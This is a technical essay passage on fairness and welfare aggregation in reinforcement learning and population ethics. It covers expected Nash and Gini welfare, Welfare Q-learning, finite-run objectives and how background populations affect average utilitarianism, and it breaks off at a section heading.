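Suppose a company has one item that it cannot split between two users. It can give the item to the first user or toss a coin for it. If the two users count equally, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good outcomes, so the gift and the toss have the same expected welfare. In his 1967 objection to Harsanyi's theorem, Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second user a chance. The table compares both options with a sure 0.49 for each user.

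| Policy | Utilitarian sum, either way | Nash welfare of expected utilities | Expected Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the item to the first user | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give each user 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Expected welfare gives the toss and the gift the same score, and the welfare of expected utilities does the same for the toss and a sure 0.5 each. A designer who cares about both distinctions could average the two Nash scores, which would give the gift 0, the toss 0.25 and the equal shares 0.49. Averaging gives up part of Harsanyi's case for adding utilities, because expected welfare can violate his Pareto premise and the welfare of expected utilities can violate independence.

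Harsanyi replied to Diamond that chance has already decided who is born into which position, so a further lottery adds nothing. That argument is unlikely to satisfy a user whom the company passes over every week. A more troubling problem arises after the lottery is held. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than pick a child. Suppose her daughter wins. If the mother still prefers tossing to handing over the treat, she will toss again, and nobody will ever get it. Machina answered that her son has already had his chance, so her situation is no longer the same as it was before the toss.

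The philosopher John Broome suggested describing outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw differs from never having had a chance, so the description of an outcome could include any unfairness in the decision. Expected welfare could then rank the toss above the gift without violating independence. However, a count of parcels would not be enough, because the designers would also have to record how the company made each decision.

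The conflict is less serious when the same users meet the system many times. Suppose the company tosses a new coin every day for 100 days. Each user expects 50 items, and the user who ends up with fewer gets about 46 on average. If the designers score each day separately, the worse-off user has 0 every day. If they score the whole period, the result is nearly equal. They therefore have to choose how long a period to score, as well as the order of averaging. A long period may suit parcel delivery but not an ambulance service, because a patient who dies waiting can't benefit from better service later.

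### Chance can link users

Chance can link users even if they have separate treatments and share no resources. Suppose the first user can have a utility of 4 for sure, or take a gamble with even odds of 0 and 10. The second user's utility is fixed, and the objective is expected minimum utility.

- If the second user has 1, the sure option gives a minimum of 1. The gamble gives a minimum of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, so the sure option is best.
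- If the second user has 10, the sure option gives a minimum of 4. The gamble gives a minimum of 0 or 10, which averages 5, so the gamble is best.

Suppose a system can give one user either a utility of 4 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0, while a second user's utility is fixed. If the system maximises the expected minimum utility, the gamble becomes the better choice once the second user's utility passes 8. When the second user has only 1, winning the gamble cannot raise the minimum above 1, but losing it lowers the minimum to 0. When the second user has 10, a win raises the minimum to 10, so the expected minimum is 5 with the gamble and 4 with the sure option. Expected Gini welfare, with weights of 3/4 on the lower utility and 1/4 on the higher, also favours the sure option when the second user has 4 (by 4 to 3.25) and the gamble when the second user has 10 (by 6.25 to 5.5).

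This link arises only when the designers maximise expected welfare and use a formula that does not split into one term per user. If they average each user's utility before applying the formula, the first user has an expected utility of 5 from the gamble and 4 from the sure option, so the gamble ranks higher under every strictly increasing welfare function. If they maximise the expected sum of square roots, the first user's term is 2 for the sure option and averages 1.58 for the gamble, so the sure option ranks higher whatever the second user has.

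Uncertainty also affects the choice between two versions of Nash welfare, the sum of logarithms and the geometric mean, which rank outcomes identically when nothing is left to chance. Suppose each of two users gets a utility of 1 or 9 with equal probability. Under one policy both always get the same utility, and under another exactly one of them gets 9. The expected sum of logarithms is about 2.20 under both policies, but the expected geometric mean is 5 under the first and 3 under the second. If a coin flip determines the second user's utility and the first user can bet on either side, the best bet under the expected geometric mean is therefore whichever side gives the second user 9. A designer who wants to treat users separately should maximise the expected sum of logarithms, which is the same for either bet.

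### When a policy needs a memory

Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that there is always a stationary policy that maximizes the welfare of expected utilities. A stationary policy sets the probabilities of its actions from the current state alone. Each user's expected utility depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For any policy that uses the past, some stationary policy has the same frequencies and therefore the same expected utilities. The result holds for every increasing welfare function, but the stationary policy may have to choose actions at random.

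Maximizing expected welfare can require a policy that remembers past rewards. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The system then gives 1 to every user except one of its choice. A policy that remembers who was rewarded first can skip that user, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. Skipping anyone else leaves that person with nothing and makes Nash welfare 0. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, which is the same whoever was rewarded first, so it skips the right user only with probability 1/n. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore at most 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users. Yet if it skips each user with equal probability, every user's expected utility is exactly 1, and the Nash welfare of these expected utilities is 1, the highest possible.

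A standard remedy is to include each user's running total in the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues show why the totals matter with a final step that can give 1 to either of two users. If the totals so far are (10, 2), Gini welfare favours helping the second user, and if they are (2, 10), it favours helping the first. The designers can then make each step's reward equal to the rise in welfare:

reward = W(totals after the step) − W(totals before it)

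With Gini weights of 3/4 for the worse-off user and 1/4 for the better-off user, moving from totals of (10, 2) to (10, 3) raises welfare from 4 to 4.75, so the reward is 0.75. Over a run, the rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise expected welfare. However, the state must include every user's total, which may make the number of states enormous. With ten users and whole-number totals from 0 to 20, there are about 17 trillion possible lists of totals for each original state.

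Siddique, Li and colleagues use this method although they set out to maximise the welfare of expected utilities. Their rewards average out to expected welfare, which can be very different. For the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), averaging the utilities first gives a Gini welfare of 0.5 with the same weights, but the expected reward is 0.25.

A policy that needs no memory can still be hard to audit. If the best policy helps each of two users half the time, helping either one today is not a mistake in itself. Cousins and colleagues conclude that auditors have to assess whole policies. In their framework, the learner at each step either takes an exploratory action or proposes a complete policy, which must be close to optimal. Their algorithm takes only a limited number of exploratory actions, even if an adversary keeps moving the system to new states and changing the welfare function.

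### Why planning becomes harder

Many planning methods rely on Bellman's principle, which holds that from any state an optimal plan reaches, the rest of the plan is also optimal. A program can then use dynamic programming, solving the last step first and working backwards. The principle can fail when the objective is the welfare of expected utilities. Siddique and colleagues describe a small problem in which the best policy from the start chooses "up" in a later state, although a planner who started in that state would choose "down". Machina's mother has the same difficulty. Her favourite plan is to toss the coin and keep to the result, but it is no longer her favourite once the coin has landed.

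Designers can avoid dynamic programming by optimising the frequencies of states and actions directly. Expected utilities are weighted sums of these frequencies, so if the welfare function is concave, the problem is convex and standard solvers can handle it. If the designers don't know in advance how the environment behaves, the system has to learn while it acts. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2023) bounds how far such a system falls short of the best policy when the objective is a concave function of long-run average rewards. The bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives and, apart from logarithmic factors, halves when the learning time quadruples.

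For expected welfare, dynamic programming works again once the state includes the totals, but the table may be too large to use. Fan and colleagues prove that no fast method can avoid this problem in every case. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among users, where each user's utility is the sum of the values they place on the items they receive. The system assigns the items one at a time. The state is the current item, the action is the user who gets it, and the reward is that user's value for it. Each deterministic policy then corresponds to an allocation with the same Nash welfare.

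Euiwoong Lee showed earlier that finding the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always get within a certain fixed factor of the maximum. Planning for expected Nash welfare must therefore also be hard to approximate, even in an environment with no randomness. With five users and 20 items, there are already about 95 trillion allocations.

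Averaging first makes the problem easier because the policy can hand out items by lottery. A 30% chance of an item counts as 30% of its value, so the policy can plan as if items were divisible. But the lottery still gives each item to one person, so the actual allocation may be very unequal.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and the table of totals may be manageable when there are few users and rewards are small whole numbers. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give a method for expected welfare with a provable approximation guarantee. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) explain in *AETDICE* that the policy takes the accumulated rewards as input and receives the whole welfare score as a single reward at the end of the run.

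### Welfare Q-learning step by step

Fan and colleagues also propose a practical algorithm called Welfare Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. In Welfare Q-learning, each entry Q(s, a) is a list with one estimate per user. The program works as follows:

1. At the start of a run, it sets every user's running total to zero.
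2. In state s, it usually picks the action a that maximises W(totals + γᶜ · Q(s, a)), where γ is the discount factor and c is the number of steps so far. It occasionally picks a random action to explore.
3. It observes the list of rewards r and the next state s′.
4. It finds the action a* with the highest W(γ · Q(s′, a*)) in the next state, ignoring the totals.
5. It moves Q(s, a) a small step towards r + γ · Q(s′, a*).
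6. It adds the discounted rewards to the totals and returns to step 2 until the run ends.

Suppose two actions have estimated future rewards of (3, 1) and (1, 2), with no discounting. On these estimates alone, the first has higher Nash welfare, since its product is 3 rather than 2. But if the totals so far are (9, 1), the program takes the second action, because the final profiles would be (12, 2) and (10, 3), with products of 24 and 30. With equal totals of (5, 5), it would take the first, since 8 × 6 = 48 is more than 6 × 7 = 42.

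Step 4 ignores the totals, so the table may describe a future that the program will not choose. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be optimal. Their proof that the table converges assumes that a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in the list that step 4 selects, which isn't true near a tie. Nash welfare ranks (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally, so a tiny change in either estimate can make the program switch from one list to the other, which changes each user's entry by 1.

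The algorithm also averages over possible future outcomes before it applies the welfare function. Suppose one action leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another leads to (0.49, 0.49) for certain. At the start of a run, the table's entry for the random action is (0.5, 0.5), so the program chooses it. Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of choice, but their algorithm corrects for past luck without guarding against unequal luck in the future.

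### When the number of runs matters

The welfare of expected utilities describes the average of infinitely many runs, but a company runs a system only finitely many times. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study this difference in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, for objectives F that depend on the share of time a policy spends in each state. Let d be the list of these shares in one run, and let dₙ be its average over n runs. The usual objective is F(E[d]), but someone who will see only n runs should care about E[F(dₙ)]. The two are equal if F is linear. Otherwise, the policy that is best for infinitely many runs may do poorly over a few runs.

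Mutti and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose designers use the policy that is best for infinitely many runs, but only n runs take place. With probability at least 1 − δ, their loss is no larger than

4LT · √(2S · log(4T/δ) / n)

Here T is the number of steps in a run, S is the number of states, and L limits how sharply F can change. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. It is also very loose. With ten steps, five states, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 327/√n. The loss in this case cannot exceed 2, so the bound gives no information until n is about 27,000.

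Three small simulations give better evidence that the loss can matter. In one, the system had to divide six steps equally among three states. The best policy for a single run took into account which states had already been visited and succeeded every time, while the best policy for infinitely many runs chose at random in every state, so some runs divided the steps unevenly.

*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) shows that the difference can remain even when runs are endless, although Mutti and colleagues had suggested that it fades. If later steps count for less, the difference can remain however long the run is. If all steps count equally, it disappears when every run eventually settles into the same set of states, but it may remain when different runs can get stuck in different sets of states. For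 example, a dispatcher who tosses a coin every morning to choose between two districts will serve them about equally in one long run, but one who tosses a coin once and then always serves the winner will serve only one district.

These papers discuss repeated runs, such as those of a robot or a trading strategy. Treating each run as a separate user is an inference, which Mutti and colleagues do not make themselves. If the users are independent and all face the same policy, the same mathematics applies, and the number of users becomes part of the objective.

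Suppose a company wants to serve half of its n users and measures its error as the squared difference between the actual share served and 1/2. If it tosses a fair coin for each user, the expected share is exactly 1/2, so the error calculated from the expected share is zero. But the actual share varies, and its expected squared error is 1/(4n), which is 0.025 with ten users and 0.0025 with 100. Santos and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the gap between the two objectives, and in this example the bound equals the actual gap of 1/(4n).

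Alternating between serving and not serving has no error if n is even, and an error of only 1/(4n²) if n is odd. But to alternate, the company must remember how it treated the previous user. The policies that Mutti and colleagues study cannot do this because they start afresh in each run.

Even without such a memory, the best treatment of one user can depend on how many others there are. Suppose a news service wants half of everything its readers see to be local news. It can toss a coin for each reader to choose between a local and a national story, or it can send everyone a digest that is 40% local. The digest's squared error from the 50% target is always 0.01. The coin's expected squared error is 0.0125 with 20 readers and about 0.0083 with 30. The digest is therefore better with fewer than 25 readers and the coin is better with more than 25, although each reader's options are the same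 in both cases.

*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) applies the same distinction to a system that learns which of several actions is best. Earlier research averaged each round's reward over chance and then took the geometric mean across rounds. The 2026 paper instead scores the actual sequence of choices. Suppose a different user arrives in each round, and the system chooses by coin toss between two treatments with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Each user's expected reward is 0.5, so the older measure is also 0.5. In a long sequence, about half the users get each treatment, and the geometric mean of their average rewards is close to √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A system scores higher on both measures if it learns quickly, but the older measure understates the harm to users who get the worse treatment.

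### Experiments from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues used Gini welfare in three simulations: the data centre described earlier, a road junction where each of the four directions counted as a user, and a conservation programme for two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat. The conservation policy could introduce otters, control their numbers, protect abalones from poachers, combine the last two or do nothing. The researchers compared standard algorithms with versions they had adapted to maximise Gini welfare, and averaged the conservation and traffic results over 50 training runs.

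In the conservation test, the standard versions produced larger total populations, but the adapted ones kept the otter and abalone populations in better balance and raised the lower one. At the junction, the standard versions had shorter average waits, while the adapted ones had higher Gini welfare. But the researchers averaged the conservation outcomes over 50 simulated ten-year periods before computing Gini welfare, so a policy that favoured otters in half the periods and abalones in the other half could have scored well.

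Fan and colleagues measured Nash welfare in each run and then averaged it over 50 runs. In their simulated taxi, Welfare Q-learning had the highest average Nash welfare. It also beat a version that used the same table but ignored the running totals, so using the totals helped. A simpler method that served one route for 227 steps before switching to the next came close. The simpler method did worse in their resource-gathering test, because an agent looking for only one resource passes by others nearby. Welfare Q-learning learned more slowly as the number of users grew.

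More recently, Kim and colleagues compared the two objectives directly by training policies on a fixed set of recorded data for a simulated taxi with two groups of passengers. They ran each policy 100 times. The policy for expected welfare served both groups in every run, while the policy for the welfare of expected utilities served only one group in each run and chose between them at random. In one comparison, after the taxi had served the first group three times, the policy for expected welfare switched to the second group, while the other policy continued with the first.

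In a navigation task with three goals, the policy that optimized the welfare of expected utilities had higher average returns, but its returns varied much more from run to run. This is some evidence that more reliable fairness comes with lower average returns, although both tests were small simulations.

Kim and colleagues also propose a family of objectives, set by a parameter α, that runs from the expected sum of logarithms (α = 0) to the sum of logarithms of expected utilities (α = 1). Suppose a coin toss gives two users utilities of (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the alternative is (4, 4) for certain. The sure option scores higher when α is below 0.5, and the toss does when α is above 0.5. In the taxi test, as α increased, runs that served only one group gradually replaced runs that served both.

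Their method extends *FairDICE* (2025), which learned from fixed data but handled only the welfare of expected utilities. The extension needs more varied data because the records must cover different running totals as well as different states. If the old taxi always served the first group, the data contain little information about what to do when the second group is ahead.

Siddique, Li and colleagues tried to make a trained policy fairer without retraining it. They trained a separate network to estimate how each action would affect Gini welfare, given the running totals, and used these estimates to adjust the original policy's action probabilities. In the otter and abalone simulation, this gave the most balanced populations of any method they compared. The results were much weaker in a simulation with four crops. For three standard algorithms, the table gives the total reward followed by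 the reward from the least-harvested crop.

| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Adjusted afterwards | Trained on Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 and 0.01 | 804 and 0.03 | 483 and 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 and 0.01 | 695 and 0.02 | 614 and 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 and 0.09 | 639 and 0.22 | 619 and 0.05 |

The adjustment raised total rewards by 15% to 21%, so the original policies did not maximize even the total. But it barely helped the least-harvested crop, possibly because the network learned mostly from runs of the original policies, which rarely harvested that crop. Only PPO trained directly on Gini welfare helped it substantially, and its total reward was 31% lower than that of ordinary PPO. The other two algorithms still neglected a crop when trained on Gini welfare, so a fair objective did not ensure a fair policy.

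## Total, average and the users a decision leaves untouched

Companies often report the average utility per user instead of the sum. For a fixed set of users, the two rank options identically. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on how researchers compare search and recommendation systems, observes that almost every experiment in that field uses the average. Because researchers test the systems they compare on the same users, the paper omits the division by the number of users and uses the sum.

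The total and the average can rank options differently when the options include different numbers of people. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) compares a group of 101 people, each with a utility of 1, to a group of 10 people, each with a utility of 10. The larger group has the higher total, 101 to 100, but its average is a tenth as high. A company faces a similar choice between a simple app that helps many people a little and a specialist tool that helps a few people a lot. Most of the theory about such choices comes from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

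### Three ways to count people

For a group of n people with utilities u₁, …, uₙ, the three standard views give these scores:

- Total utilitarianism: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Average utilitarianism: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Critical-level utilitarianism: (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

The critical level c is the utility at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The third score also equals n times the difference between the average and c. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which c is zero.

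With a fixed user set, the zero point of the utility scale did not affect which option had the larger sum. It matters when the number of people varies, because moving the zero changes each person's score and so changes a larger group's total by more. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) follows the usual convention of assigning zero to a neutral life, one that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences. If we set the zero half a unit higher, the scores of the two groups above become 50.5 and 95, and the smaller group has the higher total. A critical level of 0.5 has the same effect.

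The average is additive for a fixed set of users, but not when the number of users can change. Suppose a company can add one user with a utility of 6 without affecting anyone else. If it already has ten users at 4, the average rises to 4.18. If its ten users are at 10, the average falls to 9.64. The existing users are unaffected in both cases, yet their utilities determine whether the newcomer raises the average. The newcomer always adds 6 to the total, or 6 − c under a view with critical level c.

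Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, point out that every view that averages over a population of variable size has this feature, which is the basis of the Egyptology objection described earlier. Jeff McMahan first raised that objection in 1981. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines the same failure for single decisions, calling a person's priority inseparable if the better of two decisions can change with the rest of the policy. Someone who cares about the average cannot say which of two users to add without knowing how well off the others are.

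### The Repugnant Conclusion and the sadistic conclusions

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. For any group of people with excellent lives, there is a much larger group with lives barely worth living that has a higher total utility. For example, just over a billion people with a utility of 0.1 each would be better than a million people with a utility of 100 each. Most population ethicists have tried to avoid this result, though some, including R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, have suggested it may be acceptable.

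A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people below that level lowers the score, however many are added. But it leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than neutral can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 2, adding five people at 1 lowers the score by 5, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 3. Bossert and colleagues report that a critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the level is positive, and the sadistic conclusion only if it is zero, so no critical level avoids both.

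Average utilitarianism also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people each have a utility of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the person with the bad life as better. The average is also insensitive to the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a utility of 1. Raising all of them to 2 gives a higher average than creating any number of new people at 1.5.

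The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise in 1983, in which each extra person adds less as the population grows. One version multiplies the average by n/(n + 100). A hundred people at 10 score 5, while people at 1 never score more than 1, however many there are. But this version again leads to the sadistic conclusion. If a thousand people are at 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the score from 9.09 to 9.08, while adding ten people at 1 lowers it to 9.02. Bossert and colleagues prove that the same happens for a wide class of such compromises, provided that inequality within any group stops mattering once enough people at a single level join it.

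Work on this problem continues. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft proposal for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion without accepting something equally bad.

Hurka's compromise multiplies the average by n/(n + 100), which is the same as dividing the total by n + 100. This gives the average we would get if 100 more people, all with a utility of zero, existed whatever we chose, which helps to explain the next result.

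### What a background population does to the average

Tarsney and Thomas study the general effect of people a decision leaves untouched, whom they call the background population. They prove that if this population is large enough, average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare.

Suppose we are choosing between two groups, X and Y, and a background Z with average utility c will exist either way. Write |X| for the number of people in X, and C(X) for its critical-level score, the sum of (u − c) over its members. The average over X and Z together is then

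c + C(X) / (|X| + |Z|)

The critical level c is the average for the background group Z. Adding the people in X to Z raises or lowers the average according to how far they are above or below c. The average for Y and Z has the same form. When Z is very large, the denominators of these two averages are almost equal, so whichever of X and Y has the higher critical-level score also gives the higher average.

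The theorem gives an exact threshold. If C(X) is greater than C(Y), the average ranks X above Y whenever

|Z| > (|X| · C(Y) − |Y| · C(X)) / (C(X) − C(Y))

Let X be 100 people at 6, Y be 10 people at 9, and the background average be 5. Then C(X) = 100 × 1 = 100 and C(Y) = 10 × 4 = 40. The threshold is (100 × 40 − 10 × 100) / (100 − 40) = 3,000/60 = 50.

| People in the background | Average with X | Average with Y | Higher average |
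|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 9.00 | Y |
| 20 | 5.83 | 6.33 | Y |
| 50 | 5.67 | 5.67 | Tie |
| 200 | 5.33 | 5.19 | X |
| 1,000 | 5.09 | 5.04 | X |

With no background users, only the level of utility in each group matters, and Y's is higher. With a background of a thousand users, ten people at 9 barely move the average, while a hundred people at 6 move it about twice as far. Group size now matters, as it does under an additive view.

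### Egalitarian views in a large population

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several egalitarian views, which come to agree with prioritarian ones. One of these views subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. The penalty is α times the number of people times the mean difference, where α is a constant between 0 and 1/2. The mean difference is the average gap in utility between two people drawn at random with replacement.

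When the background is large, a few extra people hardly change its distribution, so each person's contribution to inequality depends only on their own utility and that fixed distribution. Suppose half the background is at 2, half is at 10, and α is 1/4. An extra unit of utility then raises the score by 1.5 if it goes to someone below 2, by 1 if they are between 2 and 10, and by 0.5 if they are above 10. The designer started with a measure of inequality, but the score gives less weight to gains for people who are better off, as a prioritarian would.

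The theorem also covers the standard Gini welfare from earlier sections, which equals the average minus half the mean difference. When the farm and the flats were the only customers, the shopkeeper's arrival raised the ratio of the farm's weight to the flats' weight from 3 to 5. If 600 customers are better off than the farm, and 200 of them are also better off than the flats, the ratio is 2.995. A shopkeeper who ranks between the farm and the flats then raises it only to 3.000, a change the residents of the flats would not notice. The strongest objection to Gini welfare, that bystanders change what other people receive, therefore weakens as the number of users grows, as long as no newcomer or group of newcomers is large enough to shift the distribution.

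Power means behave similarly. If the objective is the geometric mean of everyone's utility, and the background's geometric mean is m, each additional person with utility u eventually counts as log u − log m. Adding someone improves the score if their utility is above m.

One rank-based view approaches a form of leximin rather than a sum as the background population grows, so it comes to give absolute priority to the worse off. It gives the worst-off person a weight of β, the next β², the next β³ and so on, where β is less than 1. The halving weights from the data-centre experiment are the case where β = 1/2. Tarsney and Thomas compare adding two people at 99 with adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, when everyone in the background is at 100. With halving weights, the first option is better once the background contains ten people, because the person at 1,000 then ranks twelfth and has a weight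 of 1/4,096. A designer who uses halving weights for a few users should therefore not keep them for a few thousand.

### Limits of the result

No single background is large enough for every choice, because the threshold depends on the options. In the example, the numerator of the threshold is always |X| × |Y| × 3, where 3 is the difference between the two groups' averages. Making both groups a million times larger raises the threshold from 50 to 50 million. The threshold also rises when the critical-level scores are close. If the background averages 5.6 instead of 5, the scores are 40 and 34, and X wins only when the background has more than 500 people.

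Even with a large background, a company that used the average would need to know how well off its unaffected users were on average before choosing between X and Y, but it would need no other facts about them. If their average is above about 5.67, Y has the higher critical-level score and wins with a background of any size. The theorem doesn't settle the choice when the two critical-level scores are equal. Hurka's compromise has no general threshold, because the result depends on how quickly the value of adding people falls as the population grows.

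When the average agrees with an additive view, it shares that view's problems. With a background at zero, the average becomes nearly the same as the total. In the earlier comparison of 101 people at 1 with 10 people at 10, the average switches to the larger group once there are more than 9,090 people in the background. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Repugnant Addition. If the background average is positive, there is a matching sadistic result, in which adding enough people with lives worth living is worse than adding any given group in misery. This removes much of the reason for preferring the average, since it implies a version of both original conclusions, depending on who else exists, while an additive view has to imply only one.

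Tarsney and Thomas present the theorem mainly as a reason to think that the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems. The theorem does not show that adding up utilities is correct.

### Should we ignore the background?

This practical claim holds only if real backgrounds are large. Tarsney and Thomas count past animals as well as people. They assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives about 660 quadrillion past mammals, compared with fewer than ten billion people alive today.

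A background population can have a large effect even when it is smaller than one of the other groups. Suppose the present generation can give up some utility to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, and the catastrophe would prevent 100 quadrillion people from existing. Ten billion people now have an average utility of 1, the future people would average 2, and the background averages 0. With no background, average utilitarianism would justify a loss of about two billionths of a unit per present person to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. With ten trillion people in the background, it would justify a loss of four millionths, and with 100 quintillion, two hundredths, which is also the critical-level answer.

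The background remains large even if a mouse counts for less than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of 1/50 for mice, which would leave a background of about ten quadrillion. Tarsney and Thomas also try weighting animals by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex. Treating every mammal as a mouse, they get a background equivalent to about ten trillion people, a thousand times the present human population. They add that unequal weights conflict with the ideal of equal consideration for everyone. Even without any animals, past humans outnumber living ones by more than ten to one.

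Another option is to ignore everyone whom our choices cannot affect, such as the dead and any inhabitants of distant galaxies. This would explain why the ancient Egyptians seem irrelevant. But it gives up the simple idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and it can set people with identical values against each other. Tarsney and Thomas give an example with two planners who each maximise the average over people living from their own time onwards:

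- The first planner creates either one person at 0, who will die before the second planner chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later.
- The second planner then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second will no longer count that person and will choose the one at 6, since 6 is higher than 5. The first planner, who still counts both people, gets an average of 3. If the first planner creates the person at −1, the second will choose the three people at 5, because they raise the average to 3.5 and the person at 6 would raise it only to 2.5. The first planner therefore creates the person at −1. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the first planner and 5 for the second.

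A company can have the same problem if each quarter's managers maximise the average over that quarter's customers. Managers in the first quarter would have a reason to make choices they think are bad, just to influence which average their successors will see.

Ignoring people we cannot affect may also fail to shrink the background by much, because the background depends only on how many people are at each level of utility, not on who they are. If one plan gives Ann 3 and Bob 5, and another gives Ann 5 and Bob 3, both plans have one person at 3 and one at 5, so Ann and Bob belong to the background even though the choice affects them both. Tarsney and Thomas think most decisions leave the number of people and animals at each level nearly unchanged, even over the next century.

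### Changing the answer by adding people

Anyone who can add to the background population can influence a person who maximises the average. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy is an average utilitarian, everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the two galaxies can exchange only messages. To make us act like total utilitarians, the Andromedans breed an enormous number of small animals with bland lives, worth close to zero, and send us proof. This brings the background average close to zero, so we start to act as they want. We could not do the same to them, because lives that a choice leaves unaffected don't change how a total utilitarian ranks the options.

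In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas doubted that there would be many real opportunities for this, since the existing background may already be too large to shift. In the published version, they still don't consider it a strong objection, because nearly everyone can be exploited in some way.

It is a more serious problem for an online service, where new accounts are easy to create. Suppose a service has 20 users with an average utility of 5 and must choose between two projects. Project X would bring in 100 new users at 6, and project Y would bring in 10 at 9. The average would be higher with Y, at 6.33 compared with 5.83 for X. If a manager who prefers X registers four empty accounts with a utility of zero, the averages become 5.65 for X and 5.59 for Y, which reverses the decision. The total is 700 for X and 190 for Y with or without the empty accounts.

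### The average over whom?

Even if nobody is cheating, the designer of an average has to decide which people to count. Suppose the service also has 100 dormant accounts, whose owners get nothing from it, and its constituency is a town of 1,000 people. Utility here means benefit from the service, so people who don't use it normally have zero utility. But project X needs a noisy depot, which would take 1 unit of utility from each of 600 residents who never use the service.

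| Average over | Project X | Project Y | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 5.83 | 6.33 | Y |
| All accounts | 3.18 | 1.46 | X |
| Constituency, leaving out the noise | 0.70 | 0.19 | X |
| Constituency, including the noise | 0.10 | 0.19 | Y |

The average over active users favours Y because Y's 10 newcomers at 9 raise it from 5 to 6.33, while X's 100 newcomers at 6 raise it only to 5.83. X helps ten times as many new people, but this adds little to the average. The average over all accounts favours X, but only because it includes the dormant accounts, which have low utility. Neither average includes the neighbours. The average over active users matches the last row only by coincidence, since it would have favoured Y even if the depot had been silent.

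When the constituency has a fixed size, total and average benefit rank projects the same way, because the designers divide by 1,000 whichever project they choose. A fixed constituency also makes the puzzles of population ethics less relevant, since people who never sign up for an app still exist, and getting little from it does not make someone's life barely worth living. The Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a poor reason for a company to prefer average benefit per user to total benefit. There may be other reasons to favour large benefits for a few over small benefits for many, but those also apply to a fixed list of people.

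If the service has no effect on people who don't use it, designers can get the same ranking without surveying the whole town by adding up each user's gain compared with not having the service. They should not then divide by the number of users, since that would bring back the variable denominator.

Counting only active users causes trouble even when nobody new arrives. Companies often define an active user as someone who has logged in during the past month. Suppose 100 regular users are at 8, and another 100 people log in too rarely to count and are at 2. A useful monthly reminder raises the second group to 3 and makes them active. The reported average falls from 8 to 5.5, although half the people have gained and nobody has lost. (A policy can also raise the average by driving away the users it serves worst.)

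Splitting users into groups and adding up the groups' averages can be worse still. Tarsney and colleagues examine a proposal by the philosopher Kalle Grill to add up the average utility of each generation. In their example, two people in the first generation have utilities of 21 and 31, and one person in the second has 11, so the averages of 26 and 11 add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born a generation later and everyone loses one unit, the first generation has one person at 30, the second has two at 10 and 20, and the averages add up to 45. The score rises by 8 although everyone is worse off. A company that adds the average satisfaction of its paying customers to that of its free users could get the same result by moving a customer whose satisfaction is below the paid average but above the free average to the free plan.

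### Duplicate accounts

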